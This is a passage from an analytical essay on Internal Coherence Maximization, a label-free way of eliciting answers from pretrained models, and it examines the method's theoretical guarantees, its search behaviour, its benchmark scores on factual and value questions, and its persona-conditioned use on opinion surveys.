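where L* is the description length of the truth. Suppose the truth takes 20 bits and δ is 1%. With 10,000 known answers, the method is then at least 90% accurate. With 1,000 the guarantee falls to 69%, and with 100 it is only 2%. A better model improves the guarantee by making the truth shorter to describe.

The main theorem (Theorem 5.5) extends this to a distribution over labelings. With probability 1 − δ, accuracy is at least about

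E[accuracy under Q] − √[2 log₂(1/δ) / N] − √[2 / (N log₂(1/δ))] × (H[Q] + KL[Q‖P])

P is the model's distribution over complete labelings. Q is a distribution to compare it with, usually the data-generating distribution D, from which the correct answers come. The first term is the average accuracy of labelings drawn from Q. H[Q] is the entropy of Q, which measures how varied those labelings are, and KL[Q‖P] measures how far P is from Q. The guarantee is strongest when KL[Q‖P] is smallest. Qiu and colleagues conclude that a pretrained model is the best choice available because its training text is the largest sample of D anyone has.

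(The published formula has H[Q] with the opposite sign, so that more varied labelings would strengthen the guarantee. The proof's own identity gives the sign used here. This slip doesn't affect which model is best, because H[Q] doesn't depend on the model, but it matters for contested questions. With the corrected sign, disagreement weakens the guarantee.)

Qiu and colleagues stress that the theorem identifies the model with the best worst-case lower bound, which need not be the best model in typical cases. They did not compare coherence with other penalties experimentally. The theorem also requires log₂(1/δ) to be much larger than the typical description length. If labelings take 20 bits on average, δ has to be far below one in a million. The theorem uses the sequential sum and assumes a set of known answers, but ICM uses neither. Qiu and colleagues argue that pretraining supplies the known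 answers, but they only conjecture, with a heuristic argument, when maximizing coherence alone achieves the same result as the method in the theorem.

It is also harder to say what "accuracy" means for contested questions. Qiu and colleagues define it by drawing a question at random and a complete labeling at random from D, then checking whether the labeling being scored gives the same answer to that question as the drawn one. For arithmetic, every draw gives the same labeling. But if each draw is one person's answers to a set of value questions, accuracy is just the rate of agreement with a random person.

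In the two-group population, no labeling can be more than 53% accurate in this sense. With Q equal to D, the first term of the guarantee is only about 50%, which is how often two randomly drawn people agree on a question. The theorem also allows Q to be a sharpened version of D, with its probabilities raised to the power β. Sharpening makes the guarantee worse here, because with ten questions a large β concentrates Q on all-No, which is 47% accurate. Even if the model's expectations matched the population perfectly, the theorem would guarantee very little.

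The method in the theorem would switch to all-Yes given enough known answers from randomly drawn people, because all-Yes matches more of those answers. ICM has no known answers, so it can't be corrected this way.

D could instead contain a single labeling, such as the majority answers of a particular country. Accuracy would then have a clear meaning, but somebody would have to choose the country, and the theorem doesn't help with that choice.

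Qiu and colleagues discuss whether coherence might lead to a consistent set of falsehoods. They reply that the true labeling must already take fewer bits than the average labeling drawn from the model. This is a sensible condition for facts, but on value questions two opposite labelings can both meet it. In the ten-question example, all-Yes takes 3.1 bits and all-No takes 2.1, both below the average of about 5.8.

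Qiu and colleagues add that ideologies now regarded as wrong, such as the defense of slavery, usually turned out to be inconsistent with new observations, such as the idea of universal human rights. But that idea is a value judgment, and someone who rejected it could have defended slavery without contradicting themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether a model's knowledge determines one best reflective equilibrium, a state in which a person's principles and judgments about cases no longer conflict.

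### Whether the search finds the highest score

A search may also stop before it reaches the most coherent labeling. ICM is prone to this because, for each item, it proposes whichever label the model gives the higher probability, given the other labels. If nine of ten answers are Yes in the two-group example, the model gives Yes a probability of 0.85 for the tenth, so ICM proposes Yes. Once every answer is Yes, ICM never proposes No, even at a high temperature, because temperature only affects whether it accepts a proposed label.

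ICM begins with eight random labels, which can therefore decide the outcome. In the two-group example, the ninth question gets Yes if at least four of the eight are Yes, and No otherwise. Random labels meet that condition about 64% of the time, so many runs would probably end at all-Yes even though all-No scores higher.

Qiu and colleagues use a different search, Gibbs sampling, which redraws one answer at a time at random, according to the model's probabilities given the other answers. It can leave any labeling as long as the model rules nothing out completely, but this may take a long time. If the zeros in the sauce table were 0.001, a search that starts with mustard and ketchup would pick mayonnaise only about once in 350 redraws. The proof that Gibbs sampling converges assumes an unlimited number of steps, and Qiu and colleagues warn that a large β can slow the search.

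When the researchers ran a version of the method on school mathematics problems with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the answers in early runs sometimes settled into a narrow range, a problem called mode collapse. Results also varied much more between random seeds. The researchers suspect the search amplified noise from the first rounds and moved toward answers that were coherent but often wrong. Drawing each answer from the original prompt half the time reduced the problem.

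With that change, accuracy on new problems rose from about 30% to between 38% and 40%, averaged over 100 seeds per setting. Individual runs were still noisy. Average accuracy was 39% to 41% in its best round, but choosing the best round separately for each run would have given 46% to 47%.

ICM seems fairly robust to bad initial labels on factual questions. Wen and colleagues tested Llama 8B on TruthfulQA, starting the search with random labels, gold labels or entirely wrong labels. Random labels led to about the same average accuracy as gold labels, with slightly more variation. Entirely wrong labels caused a moderate drop in accuracy, but the search didn't fail. Wen and colleagues explain that a few bad labels do little harm because later steps can correct them.

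Such corrections are possible only if the model finds other labels more probable than the bad ones. This apparently happens on TruthfulQA. It doesn't happen in the two-group example, because eight identical labels, whether Yes or No, make a ninth more probable. Enough starting labels can also affect the result on factual tasks. In preliminary tests, Wen and colleagues found that labeling every item at the start, either at random or with the model's own first guesses, often left the search stuck at a poor result.

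The obvious test for value questions would be to run the search many times and count how often the runs agree on each item. Neither Wen and colleagues nor Mahbub and colleagues report doing this. ICM's 68% accuracy on the Alpaca comparisons is an average over three runs, with a spread of 0.7 points, but runs with similar accuracy can still give different answers. Two runs that are each 68% accurate on True/False items could agree on as few as 36% of them if they never got the same item wrong.

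Mahbub and colleagues' data, which include surveys and other value questions, are the right kind for the test, but they kept only the best of several runs. We therefore can't tell whether the second-best run gave nearly the same answers or opposite answers with almost the same score.

Another experiment in their paper suggests that fixing a few answers can matter a great deal. For each of the three countries on which ICM did worst (Nigeria, Indonesia and Britain), they fixed the surveyed answers to the four questions on which ICM had been least confident, then ran the search again. Coherence fell for all three countries, but accuracy on new questions rose. For Nigeria it rose by more than thirty points, to 70%, compared with only 42% when the four questions were chosen at random.

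At least for these countries, the search could reach a labeling that was less coherent but closer to people's survey answers. Mahbub and colleagues used only one random seed in this experiment, so part of the difference may come from where a particular search happened to stop.

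## Why coherence finds facts, and what its scores on value questions show

ICM's clearest successes are on questions with right answers, such as whether a solution to a mathematics problem is correct. An old argument in the theory of knowledge gives a reason to expect this. If several people who have never met give the same account of an event, the most likely explanation is usually that the event happened.

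### Independent witnesses

The American philosopher C. I. Lewis made this argument in *An Analysis of Knowledge and Valuation* (1946). He imagined witnesses who are not very reliable but independently tell the same detailed story. A story can go wrong in many ways, so they would be unlikely to all make the same mistake.

A small calculation shows how strong the effect can be. One of ten suspects committed a theft, and at first each is equally likely to be the thief. A witness names the thief 40% of the time and otherwise names one of the nine innocent suspects at random. The chance of naming any particular innocent suspect is therefore 0.6/9, or about 6.7%. When a witness names Smith, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of Smith's guilt by

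P(names Smith | Smith is guilty) / P(names Smith | Smith is innocent) = 0.4 / 0.067 = 6

The odds that Smith is guilty start at 1 to 9. They rise to 6 to 9 (40%) after one accusation, 4 to 1 (80%) after two, and 24 to 1 (96%) after three. Three witnesses who agree therefore make Smith's guilt nearly certain, even though each witness is wrong more often than right.

Much of this strength comes from the number of wrong answers available. With only two suspects, and witnesses who are right 60% of the time, three matching accusations raise the probability that the accused is guilty from 50% to only 77%, because any two witnesses who are both wrong must name the same person. A single True/False label is similar because it also has only one possible wrong answer.

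The witnesses also have to be independent. In the example with ten suspects, if the second and third witnesses each have an even chance of simply repeating the first, three accusations leave the probability of Smith's guilt at 53% instead of 96%. If they always repeat the first witness, it stays at 40%.

Finally, each witness needs some credibility to begin with. If witnesses name suspects at random, every accusation multiplies the odds by 1, and a hundred matching accusations leave the probability of Smith's guilt at 10%. Erik Olsson argues on these grounds in *Against Coherence* (2005) that agreement can amplify the credibility reports already have but can't create it. He also proved that, under any measure of coherence, a more coherent set of reports isn't always more probable than a less coherent one, even when the witnesses are independent and partly reliable. Luc Bovens and Stephan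 Hartmann reached a similar result in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003). Which of two sets is more probable can depend on how reliable the witnesses are, and a measure of coherence doesn't include that.

The Condorcet jury theorem, from 1785, makes a related point about voting. If n people vote on a question with two possible answers, n is odd, and each person is independently right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

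P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters from n. With p = 0.6, a majority of 3 is right 65% of the time, a majority of 11 is right 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 is right 98% of the time. With p = 0.4 the theorem works in reverse, and a majority of 101 is right only 2% of the time. Independence matters here too. If all 101 voters copy one newspaper that is right 60% of the time, their majority is also right 60% of the time.

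### Who the witnesses are

One model produces all of ICM's labels, and mutual predictability rewards each label for depending on the rest. A thousand labels are therefore more like one witness's long story than the testimony of a thousand independent witnesses. The story's consistency is still some evidence that it is true, because false stories are harder to keep consistent. The experiment with misleading mathematics solutions supports this weaker argument.

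The people who wrote the training text are better candidates, and they meet the conditions well for arithmetic. Many of them worked out sums on their own, their wrong answers differ, and each sum has the same correct answer for everyone. Correct solutions therefore have more in common with one another than incorrect ones do, and a model that predicts text can learn this pattern.

For contested preferences, independence is the first condition to fail. People pick up opinions from their families, churches, parties and newspapers, so a thousand people who oppose an inheritance tax may be passing on the views of a few. Their agreement shows how widely those views have spread. Annotators have the same problem. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), drawing on a large body of earlier research, argues that majority voting among annotators typically defaults to the perspective of white Western men. Hiring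 more annotators from the same background would strengthen that majority without adding much independent testimony.

Other people's opinions can also distort results on factual questions. Canavan and colleagues added to each mathematics prompt a character who agreed with one solution, chosen at random so that the opinion carried no information. The accuracy of most of the methods they tested fell by more than ten percentage points. By comparison, adding stray punctuation to one solution usually changed accuracy by less than five points.

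The witnesses must also be talking about the same thing. If one annotator prefers a reply because it is short and another prefers its rival because it is thorough, each may be reporting their own taste correctly. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of training assistants on people's comparisons of replies. It describes a range of cases, from stable preferences, through weak ones that people partly construct as they answer, to answers with no underlying preference. Annotators who construct their preferences on the spot all see the same question and layout, and could agree for that reason alone.

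The last condition, that each witness does better than chance, has no meaning until we define the right answer. If the right answer is "what most Americans say", a randomly chosen American meets the condition on any question with two answers and a clear majority. The jury theorem then guarantees that asking enough Americans will reveal the majority view. This is sometimes useful for polling, but it gives no reason to think the majority view is right in any other sense.

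### When people who disagree could still be mistaken

Some disputes that look like clashes of values rest on factual mistakes. Two people may both want fewer deaths from drug overdoses and disagree about supervised injection sites only because one believes the sites cause more overdoses. Better evidence could settle their dispute, and a model that has learned the evidence might answer better than most people. This is a reason to hope for more from ICM than from a poll. But when ICM labels "the city should open an injection site" True or False, the label doesn't show whether it depends on a fact about overdoses or on a view about drug use.

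Moral realists go further and hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, so a disagreement about inequality may be like a disagreement about the pencils. On this view, the witness argument applies directly to morality. If people's moral judgments are somewhat reliable, widespread agreement would be evidence of moral truth, and agreement between societies that had little contact would be much stronger evidence than agreement within one society. Realists can add that disagreement doesn't prove there is no moral truth, since people once disagreed about the age of the Earth.

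The hard part is showing that people's moral judgments are better than chance. Majorities in many societies accepted slavery, and if they were wrong about a moral fact, polling more of them would only have made the mistake look more certain. Sharon Street, in a well-known 2006 paper, argues that natural selection shaped human moral attitudes in ways that had nothing to do with moral truth. If so, there is a common influence behind every witness, and people would agree about many things whether or not the things were true. Realists have replies, for example that reasoning can correct inherited attitudes, and philosophers have not settled the matter. (Whether such reasoning would lead everyone to the same place is a separate question.)

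Even if moral realism is true, the existing test scores are no easier to interpret, because benchmarks for value questions mostly record what most annotators said. A method that found the moral truth would be marked wrong on questions where the majority is wrong.

### ICM's scores

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on four tasks. Each score below is the percentage of new items on which a model's answer matched the gold label, after the model was trained on labels from one of three sources.

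| Task | What the gold label records | ICM labels | Labels from people or the benchmark | Labels from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Whether the solution is right | 77.0 | 78.1 (gold) | 75.1 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | Whether the answer is true | 90.9 | 92.0 (gold) | 81.9 |
| Blog posts | Which author reported being male | 79.7 | 80.5 (gold) | 77.0 |
| Alpaca (pairs of replies) | Majority vote of four people | 68.0 | 65.5 (one person per item) | 65.2 |

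On the three factual tasks, ICM comes within about a point of gold labels. The blog posts are perhaps the best evidence for ICM, because their gold labels come from what the bloggers reported about themselves, not from anyone's judgment of the text. The five annotators Wen and colleagues hired for this task never contradicted themselves about a pair, but they were right only about 60% of the time. The model's answers were also coherent, and most of them were right.

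The TruthfulQA score is less secure. Shrivastava and colleagues point out that the consistency rule for this dataset came from the gold labels, since it required two answers to a question to get the same label whenever their gold labels matched. One question is about the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host its national government. London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg all appear as answers with the same gold label. The rule requires the search to label all four True or all four False, so a model that rejects London automatically gets the other three right. This leak probably doesn't explain the whole score, because the score drops only moderately without the rule.

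On Alpaca, there is no fact to find apart from people's preferences. Each of the dataset's own labels records one person's judgment. The model trained on ICM labels beat the one trained on these labels. Wen and colleagues find this remarkable, and suggest that helpfulness and harmlessness are so complex that even humans struggle to grasp them.

The same result could occur even if nobody struggled with the task. Suppose that in every pair, 70% of people prefer one reply and 30% prefer the other, and the gold label is the majority vote of four people, with ties broken by a coin toss. Someone who always picked the more popular reply would match the gold label 78% of the time, while someone who honestly reported their own taste would match it only 61% of the time. Text from many people is therefore a better basis for predicting the popular reply than a single annotator's judgment, even when that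 annotator makes no mistakes. The gap between trained models should be smaller, because a model that learns from many people's single judgments averages out some of their individual taste. In this example, 78% is also the highest score anyone could expect, so 68% on Alpaca might be closer to the ceiling than it looks.

### Poems about the sun

In the poem test described earlier, ICM failed to recover a preference for poems that mention the sun. This was expected, because Wen and colleagues designed the task to be impossible.

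The sun labeling's score would be more informative. The labeling follows a rule simple enough to learn from examples, so a model that has seen dozens of pairs labeled that way might predict the rest very confidently. The sun labeling could then have a higher mutual predictability than the one ICM found. Wen and colleagues don't report this comparison, so it is unclear whether ICM missed the sun labeling because it scores lower or because the search never reached it. Either way, eliciting a private taste, however coherent, would require somebody to describe it or supply a few examples.

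### The assistant trained without human labels

Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train a chat assistant. For each of 5,000 pairs of replies, the base model of Claude 4 Sonnet labeled the claim "Output A is more helpful, harmless, and honest than Output B" as true or false. They used these labels to train a reward model, which scores replies, and the assistant then learned by trial and error to write replies that score well. They trained a second assistant with a reward model that had learned from Anthropic's production-grade human labels. Both assistants trained on 250,000 episodes of mathematics, coding and instruction following.

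The two assistants did equally well on average, but the one trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. If coherence were good at finding facts and poor at finding values, one would expect the opposite. Wen and colleagues suspect that the human labels were better for mathematics and code, where annotators can check the answers.

The assistant's high scores on chat and safety may also reflect how the replies were graded. The production reward model of Claude 4 Opus, a larger model from the same company, scored all the replies. If that reward model and the ICM labels favor the same kind of reply, the assistant would score well whether or not users prefer that kind. No people graded the replies, and the results don't separate users who want different things.

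The result is also weaker than the one in an earlier version of the paper, on a page from Anthropic. In that version, the researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, and the resulting assistant won 60% of head-to-head comparisons against the one trained with human labels. Another Claude reward model judged those comparisons too. In later tests of the reward models themselves, ICM slightly outperformed 5,000 human labels with the Haiku model but did worse on average with Claude 4 Sonnet.

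### Moral judgments

Alizadeh and colleagues applied ICM to moral questions, using four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Their first test used 2,024 items from the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of about 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments on everyday behavior. One item is the claim "It's polite to quit a job with no notice." For every model, ICM's labels matched the recorded judgments on at least 81% of items. ICM beat simple prompting of both base and chat models. For three of the four models, training on ICM's labels worked slightly better than training on human labels.

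The second test, ETHICS, sorts short scenarios by moral framework. Without examples, Llama 8B agreed with 65% of the gold labels on commonsense morality, and ICM raised this to 86%. For Mistral 7B, agreement rose from 67% to 96%. On items about duties and justice, Llama 8B rose from about 58% to 80%, and Llama 70B reached 94%. Utilitarian items, which ask for the more pleasant of two experiences, were much harder. Llama 8B rose only from 52% to 60% and Llama 70B from 76% to 82%. In one such item, the narrator plays hide and seek with a younger brother, who giggles in one version and gets tired enough to nap in the other. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the low scores to the difficulty of weighing consequences. It may also matter that people can reasonably disagree about which version is more pleasant.

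These high scores show that ordinary moral opinion is salient to base models. But ETHICS leaves out ambiguous scenarios and includes only those on which annotators largely agreed, for example four out of five. Its longer cases come from a Reddit forum where users vote on who behaved badly, and were also included only if agreement was strong. The annotators were English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain. A typical item asks whether it was clearly wrong to feed a neighbor's dog expired meat. The two benchmarks also aren't independent, because the Norm Bank includes material from ETHICS.

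The third test measures bias. It combines human rights with 213 social identities to produce 8,094 statements, such as "women should have the right to equal pay". Base models failed on 12.0% of statements on average, chat models on 9.9% and ICM on 4.1%. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that ICM brings out socially aligned reasoning that is latent in the models.

ICM may have improved scores just by marking more statements True. The test measures how consistently a model affirms the rights of every group, so a method that marked every statement True would apparently get a perfect score. Mutual predictability favors giving every statement the same label unless a constraint prevents it, and Alizadeh and colleagues don't describe one. Half of the design also consists of claims about the present, such as "women have the right to equal pay", which are false in some countries, so a model that denies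 one may be describing the law correctly. Error rates were much lower for the versions with "should". ICM's improvement was smallest for religion, sexual orientation and gender identity, which are among the categories where public opinion is most divided.

### What agreement filters remove

Keeping only items on which at least four of five annotators agree removes some contested questions and makes others look uncontested. The table assumes that the annotators are a random sample of the public.

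| How the public divides | Items the rule keeps | Kept items whose gold label is the minority answer |
|---|---|---|
| 95% to 5% | 98% | almost none |
| 80% to 20% | 74% | 1% |
| 60% to 40% | 42% | 21% |
| 50% to 50% | 38% | no minority |

More than half of the closely divided questions drop out. The rest keep a label that looks like consensus, and when opinion splits 60 to 40, about a fifth of those labels contradict the majority view. A method that predicts majority opinion will score well across all the questions that remain, mainly because so many of them are uncontroversial.

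Disagreement is common in raw preference data. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the individual judgments behind two sets of paired replies. In MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs and four annotators for each, people disagreed about which reply was better in 39% of pairs, not counting those where all the preferences were slight. In HelpSteer2, with about 12,000 pairs, the figure was 24%. The public release of HelpSteer2 had only about 10,000 pairs because it left out samples with high disagreement.

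Zhang and colleagues then examined samples of the disagreements to find their causes. The most common was length, which played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. Vague requests accounted for about a fifth in each. Factual errors and other defects played a part in 14% and 24%, respectively. Disagreements about how to refuse a request made up 20% of the MultiPref cases but none of the HelpSteer2 cases. So most of these annotators differed over taste rather than morality, and more than three quarters of the disagreements involved differences of this kind rather than a simple mistake. The witness argument doesn't help with these either, because there is no common fact about how long a reply should be.

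The scores from reward models trained on such data barely show which pairs annotators disagreed about. Zhang and colleagues trained one on averaged HelpSteer2 ratings, which run from 1 to 5. It scored the two replies 1.57 points apart on average when annotators agreed, and 1.34 points apart when some strongly favored one reply and some strongly favored the other. This resembles the earlier finding that label-free methods are about as confident about politics as about mathematics, but here the false confidence comes from human labels. Zhang and colleagues got better results with a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each reply instead of a single number.

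A classifier's overall accuracy can hide much lower accuracy on the items people disagree about. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) trained small classifiers on HateXplain, a set of about 20,000 posts that three annotators each marked as hateful, offensive or normal. The annotators disagreed on nearly half the posts. A classifier trained on majority labels was 69% accurate overall, with 80% accuracy on posts where the annotators agreed and 58% on posts where they disagreed. If the dataset's creators had dropped the posts with disagreement, the reported accuracy would have been 80%.

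Some of that drop is unavoidable, because a two-to-one vote is an unreliable gold label. Muhumuza and colleagues concede that they can't always distinguish a real difference of opinion from an annotator who misread the post. But they have one good piece of evidence against carelessness. When two annotators disagreed about whether a post was hateful or merely offensive, they often highlighted largely the same words to justify their choices. They seem to have noticed the same things in the post but had different thresholds for calling it hateful. Training a separate output for each annotator and averaging the results made the classifier less confident about these posts but no more accurate.

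Neither study tested ICM, but both are relevant to its scores. High agreement with filtered majority labels is good evidence that a method recovers the common view on questions where people largely agree. Testing the method on contested questions would require keeping the items that split annotators and scoring each labeling against each side separately. If ICM scored 58% on those items, that score would not show whether it had followed the same group of annotators throughout or different groups on different items.

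### Whether coherence explains the scores

The scores might also have little to do with coherence. Shrivastava and colleagues built simpler methods from parts of ICM, leaving out the mutual predictability score. The table gives results for two of these methods across the datasets, as the share they closed of the gap between a model with no labels and a model with gold labels.

| Method | Labels as examples in the prompt | Labels for fine-tuning |
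|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Bootstrapping plus the consistency rules | 83–100% | 91–99% |

The first row shows that examples with random labels produced much of the gain in accuracy, even though such labels contain no information about which answers are right. The examples show a base model what kind of task it faces and what form the answer should take. On the mathematics problems, accuracy leveled off at about 61% with random labels and reached about 68% with gold ones. On Alpaca, accuracy with a single randomly labeled example came within a percentage point of accuracy with gold-labeled examples.

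If random labels work as well as human ones on Alpaca, the model isn't learning anyone's preferences from the examples. It already predicts which reply most people would call more helpful and harmless, and the prompt only draws those predictions out. The score then measures how well they match a majority of four annotators. The search for coherence doesn't select between rival value profiles, because the model's predictions mostly settle that choice before the search begins.

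Fine-tuning on gold labels gained roughly ten more points when the training set grew from 2,000 items to about 30,000. The simpler methods mostly gained nothing, and some collapsed to between 50% and 55%. Shrivastava and colleagues think large sets of labels teach the model something new. On a preference task, the model could partly be learning the tastes of these particular annotators, which no label-free method could supply.

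Coherence may still matter. Each round of bootstrapping builds on the last, so it tends to produce labels that predict one another even though it never computes the score. For this reason, Qiu and colleagues class it as a close relative of coherence optimization. The comparison was also indirect. Shrivastava and colleagues couldn't reproduce ICM, so they used its published scores, which a stray space at the end of the original prompts may have lowered.

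The Claude 4 Sonnet assistant, the most ambitious result published for ICM, is consistent with this explanation because it came from something close to bootstrapping with consistency rules. The search described earlier was too slow for it, so Wen and colleagues used a variant that starts with the model's own guesses. The variant divides the items into groups, trains a model on all but one, uses that model to relabel the remaining group, repairs contradictions and repeats. It never computes the total score or rejects a label for lowering that score.

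Two experiments suggest the opposite. Wen and colleagues compared ICM's labels with randomly altered labels that were equally accurate, and ICM's always worked much better as examples. Mahbub and colleagues did the same with value questions, altering ICM's labels for each persona until they were less coherent but matched just as many survey answers. On two collections of opinion surveys, one international and one American, the less coherent examples did about eight points worse. On the international one, they were no better than no examples. Mahbub and colleagues conclude that coherence, not the accuracy of individual labels, makes examples useful.

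That conclusion may be a little too strong. Random alteration changes both which labels are wrong and how well the labels fit together. ICM's errors probably fall on questions where the model has reason to be unsure, while random errors also fall on easy questions, where a wrong label is especially confusing. Wen and colleagues' explanation is that ICM's labels are closer to the model's understanding of what a correct label is. That would make them good examples for the model whether or not its understanding is right.

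The survey results also seem to conflict with Shrivastava and colleagues' success with random labels. One likely reason for the difference is that Mahbub and colleagues gave their examples to a chat model, which can already answer survey questions and gains little from seeing the format. Another is that their prompts named a country, a party or a type of user, so the examples could show how that group answers. Labels that mixed several groups' answers would have added very little.

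## How the persona in the prompt changes the answer

If several value profiles are each coherent, we could look for one labeling per group instead of a single labeling for everyone. ICM would return one labeling for Nigerians, another for Japanese people and a third for American Republicans. These labelings could differ without contradicting each other, because they would describe different people. Mahbub and colleagues propose roughly this. They hypothesize that a pretrained model has learned distinct value profiles for the populations in its training text, and that a search for coherent labels can elicit the profile of the persona named in the prompt. They reason that a persona's position on one issue limits the positions it is likely to take on related ones.

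### A separate search for each persona

The persona appears in every item. For example, one item gives a survey question about whether women should have equal rights with men, then the claim that most people from Brazil would answer "Should". The base model, Llama 70B, labels the claim True or False, and ICM searches for the most coherent set of labels for Brazil alone. The labeled items then serve as examples in a prompt for the chat version of the same model, which labels new items about Brazil.

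Mahbub and colleagues did this with four datasets. GlobalOpinionQA contains international survey questions, and they used 180 that had answers from all 13 of their countries. OpinionQA contains American survey questions, and its personas were Democrats, Republicans and Independents. Persona-Tailoring contains pairs of replies and descriptions of the people who might prefer them. The researchers used keywords to sort these descriptions into four types of reader, such as one who wants short, factual replies and one who wants an empathetic coach. In OvertonBench, the model writes open-ended answers to sensitive political questions, and another language model scores how well each answer represents a political group.

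| Data | Personas | Score with ICM labels | Score with gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalOpinionQA | 13 countries | 71.7% | 71.2% |
| OpinionQA | 3 US political affiliations | 81.9% | 81.0% |
| Persona-Tailoring | 4 reply styles | 78.7% | 79.2% |
| OvertonBench | 3 US political affiliations | 4.29 out of 5 | 4.44 out of 5 |

ICM's examples were about as useful as gold examples throughout, and more useful than no examples. With no examples, the chat model scored 63.9% on GlobalOpinionQA and 69.5% on OpinionQA. On OvertonBench, the score for Republicans rose from 2.80 to 3.88, while the score for Democrats started at 4.75 and barely changed.

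These results come from the model that did best. On GlobalOpinionQA, ICM achieved only half to two thirds of the improvement from gold labels with most of the five other models tested. With the weakest, OLMo-3-7B, using ICM's examples gave worse results than using no examples on three of the four datasets. A related thesis by Pei, *Internal Coherence Maximization for Unsupervised Persona-Conditioned Value Specification in Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), gives 81.93% for ICM and 81.03% for gold labels on OpinionQA. These figures closely match those in the table and probably come from the same experiment, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

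### Equally accurate but less coherent labels

In the comparison described earlier, Mahbub and colleagues altered ICM's labels to make them less coherent but equally accurate. Suppose ICM mislabels five items for Republicans, all about trade. An altered set could also contain five errors, but spread over guns, schools, taxes and trade, so that the labels look less like the views of any one group.

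The reported gap of roughly eight points on both surveys may be too large, since the results for the separate parts of GlobalOpinionQA show a smaller one. In those results, the altered examples average 67.0%, which is less than five points below ICM and three points above no examples. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, because ICM's examples did better in 23 of 24 combinations of model and dataset. Apparently, a persona's name doesn't give the model all the information it can use, and a set of answers that fit together helps it settle on one profile.

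In an appendix, the researchers also tested whether the model contradicts itself. For questions with two exclusive answers, such as "Agree" and "Disagree", they asked the model about each answer separately and counted the response as stable if it labeled exactly one of them True. Responses were stable more often with ICM's examples than with gold examples or no examples. The model's confidence was also closer to its accuracy with ICM's examples than without examples. On GlobalOpinionQA, the average gap was 15 points instead of 19.

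Stability is a weak requirement, though. On GlobalOpinionQA, the base model without examples was very stable but right only 54% of the time. A model that always chose "Agree" would be perfectly stable, and so would one that always chose "Disagree", so the test can't show that a persona has only one coherent labeling, or that a second search would return the same one.

### Groups that gained nothing

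Accuracy rose a good deal for Turkey and Jordan with ICM's examples. It did not rise significantly for Nigeria or Russia, and it fell for Brazil. In the American survey, accuracy rose for Democrats and Republicans but not for Independents.

ICM's own labels matched the survey's answers on about 90% of items for each party but on only 76% for Independents. People call themselves Independent for many reasons, and some of them vote reliably for one of the two parties. Independents have no platform that would let a model predict the rest of their answers from a few, so coherence is less useful for finding those answers.

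The differences between countries are harder to explain. Mahbub and colleagues suggest that the training text for some countries is sparse or unrepresentative. But ICM's labels were about 79% accurate for both Russia and Jordan, and only Jordan benefited. With 180 questions per country, some of these differences may also be due to chance.

### Repairing a labeling with four answers

In the repair described earlier, Mahbub and colleagues held four survey answers fixed for each of Nigeria, Indonesia and Britain. They chose the question on which ICM was least confident in each of four overlapping portions of the data. They call the exercise a simulation, so they presumably took the "human" answers from the existing survey data and did not ask anyone in Nigeria.

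They compared this with choosing questions at random and with active learning, which chooses questions on which the chat model is unsure after seeing the examples. The table gives the accuracy on new questions, with the coherence of the labeling in parentheses.

| Country | ICM least confident | Active learning | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 70% (142) | 37% (108) | 42% (99) |
| Indonesia | 61% (150) | 54% (149) | 54% (138) |
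| Britain | 76% (125) | 72% (112) | 61% (102) |

(These coherence scores are positive, so they can't be plain sums of log probabilities. Only comparisons between them mean much.)

Mahbub and colleagues report a gain of about 33 points for Nigeria. A final accuracy of 70% would put the starting point near 37%, but they describe the starting point as roughly even. If they mean about 50%, the gain is closer to 20 points, which is still large for four answers.

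Coherence fell after the repair, as we should expect. Holding an answer fixed leaves fewer labelings to choose from, so the best available score can't rise. But accuracy rose, so the most coherent labeling that ICM had found for Nigeria can't have been the one closest to Nigerians' answers. A search for coherence can therefore settle on the wrong profile even for a single named group.

Coherence was still useful once some answers were fixed, since in each row of the table the most coherent of the three repaired labelings is also the most accurate. For Nigeria, 92% of the labels matched the survey after the repair, compared with 77% in the main experiment, and the four corrections alone are unlikely to account for that increase. The fixed answers seem to have moved the search toward a different profile, and the model's predictions then determined the remaining labels. For Indonesia, label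 accuracy was lower after the repair (75%, compared with 82% in the main experiment), even though accuracy on new questions rose.

These results come from only three countries and one random seed. How the three were chosen is also unclear. The main text describes them as the countries where ICM did worst, but an appendix describes them as those where the differences were statistically significant. If significance played a part in the choice, chance probably inflated the gains. Results for the other ten countries did not change significantly. Pei's thesis also tested corrections from people, but on a different part of OpinionQA from its main results, so that test doesn't settle how reliable the repair is.

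### A question about values becomes a forecast

How most Brazilians would answer a question is a matter of fact. This makes the persona version of ICM much easier to evaluate than the version without one, and may be why it works as well as it does. But with a persona, the model is predicting an opinion, which it can do well without sharing or endorsing that opinion, just as a Democratic pollster can predict what Republicans will say.

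*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) compares asking a model to answer as a persona from a country with asking it to forecast what a respondent from that country would say. Across 13 combinations of language and country, the forecast followed the direction of the country's real answers better than the persona did in all 13 for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in 11 for Qwen, and in 7 for Claude.

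Forecasts also seem to work better for some kinds of opinion than others. In *Whose Norms?* (2026), language models matched people's judgments about social norms more easily than people's own choices. Adding a persona brought Qwen and OLMo closer to the rates at which people gave each answer, but moved GPT, Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek further away.

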